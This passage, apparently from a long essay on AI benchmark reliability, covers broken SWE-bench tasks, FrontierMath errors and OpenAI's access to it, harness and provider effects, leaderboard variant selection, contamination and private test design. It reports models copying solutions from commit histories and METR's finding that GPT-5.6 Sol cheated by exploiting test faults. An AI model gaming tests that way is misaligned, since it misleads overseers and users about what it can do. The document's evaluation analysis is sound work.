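OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. It used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents then investigated those tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher finally judged 200 of them to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249 as broken. These figures are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% is broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

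Before the audit, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a model without inside knowledge could hardly have passed more than 70%. Lenient tests in some broken tasks explain part of the difference, and models may have guessed some unstated requirements. Copying may also have raised the scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes.

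At least three outsiders (the post's author, the commenter and Artificial Analysis) found serious problems with SWE-Bench Pro without needing permission. The post appeared about five months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Readers could check the post's conclusion for themselves because the tasks it discussed were open to inspection.

### Errors in a mostly private benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, commissioned from professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

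In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Among the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

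Only 12 of the problems were public, so outsiders had little chance of discovering how widespread the errors were. If those 12 had been a random sample from a set with errors in 42% of its problems, the probability that all of them were sound would have been

$$0.58^{12} \approx 0.0014,$$

or roughly one in 700. A patient mathematician would then almost certainly have found something. But an owner has good reason to pick clean examples for publication, and nothing suggests that Epoch chose these at random. The contributors could check their own problems, and OpenAI, which had access to most of the set, could have checked many more.

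Secrecy doesn't seem to have delayed Epoch's correction, though. Epoch announced the errors about 18 months after it had introduced FrontierMath, and OpenAI also took 18 months to publish its audit of SWE-bench Verified, which was fully public. Both organisations had help from AI models that didn't exist when they built the benchmarks, and OpenAI says such help has made faults much cheaper to find. Epoch also reviewed and repaired its entire benchmark, whereas OpenAI examined only part of SWE-bench Verified and then abandoned it. But because FrontierMath was secret, no outsider could have reported the errors earlier, as the LessWrong author did for SWE-Bench Pro, or can now confirm that the corrections are right.

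*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's repost of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. This fits Hardt's argument that rankings can survive errors that distort scores. A reader who had used the old scores to compare models was probably not misled much, but one who had used them to judge how much research mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

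### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who could see it

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The same day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, but did not explain that OpenAI could see the problems.

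The details came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. Epoch had asked the mathematicians to keep their problems strictly confidential and not even email about them. According to the post, most contractors believed that nobody but Epoch would have the questions and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the lack of openness had been a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said there was a verbal agreement not to use them for training.

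Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The agreement did not prohibit Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but Epoch admitted that many of them hadn't known.

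It was also unclear whether Epoch already had a *holdout set*, problems that it would keep from OpenAI so that it could check scores independently. Besiroglu's reply read as though the set existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25%. Epoch planned to include 50 problems and give OpenAI only the statements, not the solutions. Withholding the solutions gives some protection, but a developer that has the statements can still pay mathematicians to solve the problems or see which topics to practise.

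How OpenAI used its access is harder to establish. On 21 January, Meyer (2025) reported that the company had not yet answered Fortune's question about whether it had used the problems to train o3. Within days, an OpenAI employee named Nat denied any such use in a statement reposted in *bruce's Shortform*. He wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

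If this is accurate, OpenAI neither trained o3 on the problems nor used them to choose between versions of it, and the 25% is a fair result. Glazer said that he personally believed the score was legitimate. But the denial rests on records that only OpenAI has, and it covers only two models, while OpenAI kept its access to the problems afterwards. In November 2024 a reader had reason to think that no developer had seen the problems, but by the end of January the reader had to rely on an unwritten promise and an employee's word. The economist Paul Romer wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. That seems too strong, because one developer's privileged access doesn't undermine the other developers' scores, though it does make comparisons between their models and OpenAI's less reliable.

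Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can therefore take the access into account, though disclosing it doesn't make it harmless.

### When the examiner also sells the textbooks

A company may write private tests and also sell training data to the developers whose models it tests. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that this is a conflict of interest because the company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. Their main example is Scale AI, a data company whose customers included OpenAI and Cohere. It also ranked their models on its own leaderboard, using secret prompts and expert graders. Bansal and Maini accept that secret prompts are harder to train on and that expert graders can produce better questions. But they suggest that evaluators should declare their financial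 ties to developers and separate the two businesses internally, as financial firms have to.

Bansal and Maini also argue that bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write example answers for training and later grade models' answers, they will tend to favor models that write as they do, and a model trained on their examples will write that way.

Bansal and Maini tested this idea with language models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal ratings on a popular leaderboard at the time, each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's. Both models then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which answer was better.

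| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whose answers trained A | 407 | 396 |
| Claude, whose answers trained B | 314 | 489 |

GPT-4o split its choices almost evenly between the two models, while Claude chose the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time. The difference is too large to be chance. Model A's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, changed by 44 points depending on the judge, which is more than the leads of 5 to 20 points that developers have publicly boasted about.

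Bansal and Maini go on to calculate how much each judge favours its own model:

$$\frac{407-314}{407+314} \approx 12.9\% \quad \text{for GPT-4o}, \qquad \frac{489-396}{489+396} \approx 10.5\% \quad \text{for Claude}.$$

The two percentages divide the same disagreement between the judges, 93 in both cases, by different totals. They can't show that the judges differ in how biased they are, although the paper takes them as a sign that this may be so. If model B is better, Claude may be judging fairly and GPT-4o may have all the bias, but if the two models are equally good, the bias is nearly all Claude's. Finding out which is true would take a third judge with no connection to either model.

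The experiment therefore supports the general worry but gives little idea of how large the effect is at a real company. One language model, with one consistent style, wrote every training answer and made every judgement. A real data company employs many people with different tastes, and its clients also train on data from elsewhere. Both differences should weaken the effect, but a real company also has a financial motive, which the simulated companies lacked and which could strengthen it.

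The experts' taste matters much less when answers are right or wrong, as in FrontierMath, where software compares a model's answer with the correct one. A conflict of interest can still affect such a benchmark through the choice of problems and who can see them beforehand.

### What a trusted owner's word can establish

A benchmark's owner can keep the items secret and still publish much about how it used them. For FrontierMath, Epoch provides the full prompt, the limit of a million tokens per problem, the code that runs the test, complete logs for the public problems and a dated list of corrections. A reader who trusts Epoch can reasonably believe that a model got its reported score under those conditions and, allowing for OpenAI's access to some of the problems, that one model beat another when Epoch tested both in the same way.

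Readers also have reason to trust some owners more than others. The company with the 92% score wrote the tasks, trained the model, ran the test and profits from the result. Epoch doesn't sell the models it tests, although it has taken money from a company that does. It also announced that 42% of its own benchmark had needed correction, which hardly anyone outside Epoch could have discovered. That is decent evidence that it would report other problems with the benchmark.

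An honest owner can still miss errors, however. Epoch presumably believed its answer keys in 2025, and anyone who trusted Epoch then was relying on a set with faults in a large share of its problems. A trusted owner's opinion also can't settle what a score means. Wohnig and colleagues complain that private benchmarks transfer scientific authority to whoever runs them, and this matters most for claims about capability. Mathematicians could reasonably dispute whether FrontierMath's problems represent mathematical research, but most of them have seen only twelve of the problems.

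An owner who can run the test independently of the developer can also notice when the developer's reported scores don't match their own. When Epoch tested OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath at its "high" setting, the model scored 11%, lower than OpenAI had reported. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a member of Epoch's team wrote that they didn't know what the higher scores meant. The difference might have come from extra computing power, tools, or taking a majority vote over many attempts.

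## Which details besides the dataset change a score?

OpenAI and Epoch got different scores for o3-mini on a benchmark whose items are mostly secret, but two evaluators can also get different scores when every item is public. A published dataset gives the questions and the correct answers, but evaluators can still differ in how they prompt the model, which company's computers they run it on, how long they let it work, and what their scoring software accepts as an answer.

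### One question from prompt to score

GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science benchmark GPQA, is one of the simpler benchmarks to run. Each question has four options. Suppose the right answer to one question is C.

Whoever runs the test has to write a *prompt* around the question. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found three different wordings. One program's prompt instructs the model to think step by step. Two others add that the last line of the reply must be "Answer:" and a letter. The fourth requests only the letter of the right option.

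The programs also have different defaults for *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model writes. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number $z_i$, and chooses token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If the model would choose between two continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at 0.5. At 0 it always takes the likelier one. The four defaults are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. At any temperature above 0, the model may answer C on one run and B on the next.

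The model then has to work through the problem within a token limit. Epoch found that gpt-oss-120B, an openly released OpenAI model, needs more than 32,000 tokens on this benchmark. If the limit cuts the reply off before the model has given a letter, the item normally counts as wrong, even if the model's working was leading to the correct answer. A time limit can have the same effect, and the default in Epoch's runs was ten minutes.

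Finally, software searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the answer key. A strict search for "Answer: C" will find nothing if the model ends with "so the third option is correct". Benchmarks with free-form answers often use a second language model to grade them, and Epoch notes that the choice of grader can change the score considerably.

On GPQA-Diamond, the prompt and temperature may not matter much. Epoch ran gpt-oss with several combinations and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points. The noise in a comparison between settings is somewhat smaller, because they all use the same questions, and an unusually hard selection would lower every score. But Epoch also saw variation in the same range when it kept the implementation the same. It also reports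 that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs. Older models were more sensitive to the prompt, and the prompt can still matter a lot when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

### Scaffolds and providers

On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to explore a codebase, edit files and run programs, and the scaffold determines which tools it has. Epoch found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Differences that large could easily reverse the ranking of two competing models.

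According to Epoch, running every model in the same simple scaffold makes comparisons easier, while a commercial product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives a better idea of what a model can do at its best. However, an evaluator who adjusts the scaffold for each model may end up tailoring it to the benchmark.

Each coding problem also needs a working computer environment. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the other 23. A two-point lead over a model that had attempted all 500 could therefore disappear once the missing problems were counted.

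Evaluators often run a model on another company's computers, and the choice of company can change the score. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model, so an evaluator may have a dozen providers to choose from. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond this way, and GLM-4.6's accuracy ranged from around 80% to below 40% across 15 providers, according to The Decoder.

The providers were supposedly all serving the same model. But some rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or incomplete replies, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. If a share $r$ of the requests fails in this way and each failure counts as a wrong answer, a model with an accuracy of $a$ will score

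$$a(1-r).$$

Losing half of the replies is enough to turn 80% into 40%.

Epoch wanted to compare the providers, so it retried each question up to three times before counting an error as a wrong answer. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in its benchmark results. The low scores are therefore good evidence about the service those providers' customers would have received, but poor evidence about GLM-4.6.

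When Epoch reached gpt-oss through an intermediary called OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason didn't reach Amazon's service correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who had tested only one level would have seen a plausible score and no error message. The software that connects to a model can also change its score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports scoring 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with its own interface than with the industry's usual one.

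Publishing the code removes much of this uncertainty, but not always all of it. Epoch AI describes its published task definitions as "extremely close" to the code it ran and plans to link each result to the exact version.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

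| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Memory evidently mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

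OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

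OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because they match how its models run in its own products. That is a good argument for readers considering those products. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies' models, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface alone. But a common interface isn't entirely neutral, because it lowers scores most for models trained to rely on features it lacks.

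Both of Astra's scores can be correct because they support different claims. The 62.7% shows that Astra is much better at these games than Sol, which scored 7.8% under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% shows that Astra plays them almost perfectly with OpenAI's memory features. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though those scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done this.

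Comparing 99.9% with Sol's 38.3% would be better but still imperfect, because Sol played the public games and Astra played a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, so the 99.9% doesn't prove that Astra is better than its competitors. ARC Prize says that neither result shows that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

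The date of an ARC-AGI-3 score also matters. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, in April 2026 the organisation began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best. The same moves can therefore earn a higher score after the change.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Some agent benchmarks have awarded full marks for tasks that the agent had not solved, so an evaluator has to decide how to treat such runs.

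METR normally counts them as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The estimates differ so much partly because few of the tasks are long. In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but that is still few enough for a handful of results to move the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

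The 11.3-hour figure is an estimate of the length of task Sol can complete while obeying the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show that it would have failed honestly. The figure of more than 270 hours is the length of task for which Sol can get the scoring software to accept its work, whether or not it cheats. That matters to people who design such software, but it isn't evidence of programming skill. The 71-hour figure leaves out the runs in which Sol cheated. It probably overstates the model's skill, because the model probably cheats when honest work is hard. It would be a fair estimate if cheating were unrelated to difficulty.

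METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Even Sol's rank depends on which one is used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* compares Sol with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. Sol comes out either below that figure or far above it. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

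METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might have changed all three estimates. In November 2026, METR released a test with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This test would help with the shortage of long tasks, but it would still need a rule for cheating.

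### The best of 27 variants

A fully documented score can mislead if it is the best of many and the others stay private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

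$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}},$$

so a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time.

The site let companies test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

Suppose that all 27 were equally good, with a true score of $s$, and that each measured score had a standard error of $\sigma$. Any one variant would have only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. But the chance that at least one of the 27 did so would be

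$$1 - 0.9772^{27} \approx 0.46,$$

and the expected value of the highest score would be

$$E[\max(\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_{27})] \approx s + 2.0\,\sigma.$$

With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best variant would score about 22 points too high on average, even if every vote were genuine. The usual confidence interval wouldn't show this bias, because it is calculated as if the company had measured one model once.

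Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish whichever score is higher.

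The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another that testing twenty adds about 50. LMArena objects that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a benefit of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so LMArena's estimate is plausible if the variants hardly differ.

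Larger gains require variants that actually differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, the scores were 38 points apart, a gap that noise alone would rarely produce. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If such a lead is real, it will persist as new votes come in, but it shows only that Arena's visitors prefer the model's answers, and the model may not be better at other things.

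The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard wasn't the one that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said that the leaderboard version was customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the released version to the site.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena had a reputation to defend. Each side is partly right about whether the policy was secret. A passage that Willison (2024) quoted a year before the paper said that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, but it didn't mention testing many variants at once.

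LMArena stated this explicitly in its September 2025 policy. Under that policy, it also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also requires companies that want a leaderboard score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release.

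Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by permanently publishing the scores of all variants and setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in October 2026, still lets companies try multiple variants and get the results privately. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried, so readers can't do the calculation for a new model themselves.

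A developer that runs its own tests can choose among prompts, scaffolds and repeated runs in the same way. Even Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six scores, although the others are so close that choosing the highest hardly matters. Results that change without explanation are a bigger concern. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five results in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

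## Does publishing a test spoil it?

Publishing a test can spoil it, because a model that trains on the items often enough can repeat the answers without being able to solve the problems. But if the items are secret, outsiders can't check them. Much of the debate is therefore about which parts of a benchmark to hide, and for how long.

### How items reach training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, and that text includes benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a new benchmark soon spreads to repositories, forums and other people's datasets. A developer who removes the original file may still collect one of the copies. Some copies are paraphrases, which are harder to filter out. If someone rewrites the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips to be about a baker's rolls,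 a filter that searches for matching text will miss it. A model can also learn test answers by training on the output of another model that was exposed to the test.

A private test can leak as well. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and the developer may log them. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that human exams carry less risk, because a pupil remembers only a little of the test, while a model's developer receives every question.

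*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, most private benchmarks count as leaked the first time someone tests a commercial model on them. The rule is sensibly cautious, but a question in a company's logs does no harm unless it ends up in training data or someone at the company studies it.

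A developer can also tune a model towards a test without training on any of its items. The developer can write thousands of similar exercises to train on, or try many versions of the model and keep whichever scores best. Hiding the items doesn't prevent this if the developer knows what kind of test it is and gets a score for each version.

Older evidence suggests that reusing a test does less damage than one might expect. On Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, teams see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, but a hidden part determines the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues found that the ranking on the first part predicted the final ranking very well, even though thousands of teams may enter one competition. Evidence from ImageNet supports the same conclusion. But those competitors mostly used training data that the organisers supplied, whereas a language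 model's training data may include the test answers.

### How much contamination raises a score

Finding test items in training data doesn't show that they raised a model's score. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that detected contamination levels of up to 45% on common benchmarks, but a model trained on trillions of words may retain nothing useful from an item that appeared once. Measuring the effect takes an experiment in which researchers control how many copies of the test items are in the training data.

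Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. With about 100 copies, their scores jumped to the top of the scale.

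When the researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to between 0 and 0.04%, regardless of model size or the number of copies in the comparison. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics they could apply to other problems.

It's hard to say how many copies would matter for a frontier model. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect, which suggests that a frontier model would need many more copies. But they also found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The models in the experiment could also solve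 almost none of the problems without having seen them in training. A model that can already work through most of a problem might benefit from much weaker memorization.

Long answers give some protection. Suppose a model has memorised a solution and reproduces each token with a probability of 99%. If a single slip ruins the answer, the chance of reproducing a solution of $T$ tokens is

$$0.99^T,$$

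which is 37% for 100 tokens but only 2% for 400. The real models behaved roughly like this when they wrote with some randomness. At 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. At a temperature of 0, heavily contaminated models reproduced long solutions almost as easily as short ones. A multiple-choice test gets little of this protection, because the model only has to remember a letter.

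Researchers can compare a finished model's scores on an old test with its scores on a new one of the same kind. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school maths problems designed to mirror GSM8K. Cruz and Aji (2026) report in *LLM Olympiad* that accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. Truong and colleagues describe a small test in 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If both sets were equally hard, the chance that all ten solved problems would be older ones is about 1 in 185,000. These models are old, so the figures don't show how much contamination inflates scores today.

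The best argument for secrecy may be that publication is irreversible. The owner of a private test can still release it later, but can never be sure of getting every copy back after that. Outsiders also struggle to detect contamination afterwards, because developers seldom let them search the training data.

### Hazardous content, personal data and licences

Some test items would be dangerous to publish even if no model trained on them. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may have to include accurate details about making them. Cruz and Aji give a milder example, tests that try to trick an AI system into following hidden instructions. Attacks that succeed would also work for criminals. Cruz and Aji suggest that organisers delay the release, remove the critical strings, or warn the affected companies first.

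Protecting personal data can be another reason to withhold test items. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, the broad public comparison of models, withholds some items in its medical version to protect patients' confidentiality. A benchmark's creator may also have permission to use exam questions or news articles for testing but not to republish them.

Privacy and safety remain reasons to withhold test data long after contamination stops being a concern. Once testing is finished, nobody needs to keep the answers secret to protect the scores, but patient records are still confidential and instructions for making a weapon are still dangerous.

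### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's *content* private and making its *design* public. The content consists of the questions, the answer keys, and the scoring rules. The design covers the construct the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

The case for keeping test content private draws on *strategic classification*, which studies what happens when people know the rule that will judge them. If a bank announces that it favours applicants with few credit cards, applicants may cancel cards without becoming more likely to repay a loan. The bank can discourage this by keeping its rule secret or adding randomness to it. Similarly, a developer who knows exactly what a benchmark contains can raise a model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

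A later paper, *Strategic Evaluation* by Truong, Wang and colleagues, extends the argument to AI. It models a contest between a developer and an evaluator that doesn't know every task that matters. Suppose ten kinds of task matter equally and the evaluator has tests for three. If it publishes the three, a developer that cares only about the score will work on those and ignore the rest. But if the evaluator will draw one task at random and the developer thinks any of the ten could come up, the developer's best plan is to improve at all ten, so the evaluator encourages progress even on the seven kinds it can't test.

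This works only if the developer has suitable beliefs. Let $\mu$ be how much each task matters to society and $\tilde\pi$ the developer's belief about how likely each one is to come up. The paper proves that

$$\text{loss to society} \le 4B \cdot TV(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that any two models can show on a task. $TV$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is below a quarter. For a developer who expects only the three published kinds of task, the distance is 0.7.

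Repeated testing also gives the secret away. In the model, a developer who has observed $m$ tasks from a universe of $N$ has learned enough to weaken the bound to

$$4B \cdot \frac{m}{m+N}.$$

This guarantees nothing once $m$ reaches a third of $N$. With 100 tasks and a leaderboard that reveals ten a week, that happens in the fourth week. Revealing fewer tasks each week would delay it, but scores based on fewer tasks are noisier. The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding new kinds of task, because new examples of the old kinds let the developer keep specialising.

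The incentive argument is hard to reconcile with a public design because it depends on developers being unsure which *kinds* of task they will face. If the design document specifies only "mathematical reasoning", developers stay unsure, but critics have almost nothing to examine. Adding enough detail for critics would also let developers know what to practise.

### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests with their proposal. The table follows their descriptions.

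| Test | Hidden | Public |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions test | Questions in current use | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| Face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute | Test images | Protocols, results and analyses of errors |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard | Test sets and scoring thresholds | Broad categories of task and the general method |
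| Chatbot Arena | New prompts, until visitors write them | Prompts, votes and the ranking formula |
| HELM | Some medical items | Nearly everything else |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal, and it has an advantage that few AI benchmarks share. Colleges that admit students using SAT scores later see their grades, so they can check whether the scores predict grades without seeing the questions. Companies could build similar trust in an AI benchmark by publishing how well its scores had predicted their own results with the models. This evidence would support using the scores to make predictions, but it wouldn't establish which ability the benchmark measures.

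NIST can keep its test images from the companies it evaluates because they submit their software and NIST runs it. But anyone who tests a language model on its developer's computers has to send the developer the test. SEAL tries to reduce the risk by excluding models that may have already seen the prompts. Its owner also sells training data to developers, so readers have to take more on trust from SEAL than from NIST.

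Chatbot Arena shows a weakness in the division between content and design. Truong and colleagues call its prompts "highly private" but also say that the site releases all of them. The site is protected because its visitors keep writing new prompts. Truong and colleagues also count its ranking formula as content, and they conclude that such rules should be private because companies can exploit them. That seems a mistake, because a reader who doesn't know how a benchmark turns answers into a score can't tell what the score means. Elsewhere in the paper, Truong and colleagues list scoring methods among the things to publish.

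### Judging items that nobody can read

Outsiders can't fully judge a test's content validity from its published design, because the design describes what the creators meant to include. An accurate design document for the Icelandic version of HellaSwag might have described the test as thousands of questions on commonsense reasoning in Icelandic. Ingimundarson and colleagues discovered the bad translations only by reading the questions.

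A description of a test can still expose some faults. If it shows that a test of "legal reasoning" covers only tenancy agreements, a lawyer can object without seeing the questions. But the description can't reveal errors in the answer key or unintended shortcuts in the questions.

Small errors in test items can hide large differences between models. Cruz and Aji describe how Vendrow and colleagues corrected GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original test, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Vendrow and colleagues could correct the test because GSM8K is public.

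Independent experts could do this check privately by reading a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. Their verdict would be much better evidence than a design document alone. But people who hadn't seen the questions couldn't challenge the experts' judgments about particular ones, and whether a question tests reasoning or knowledge often depends on its details.

### Do hidden tests last longer?

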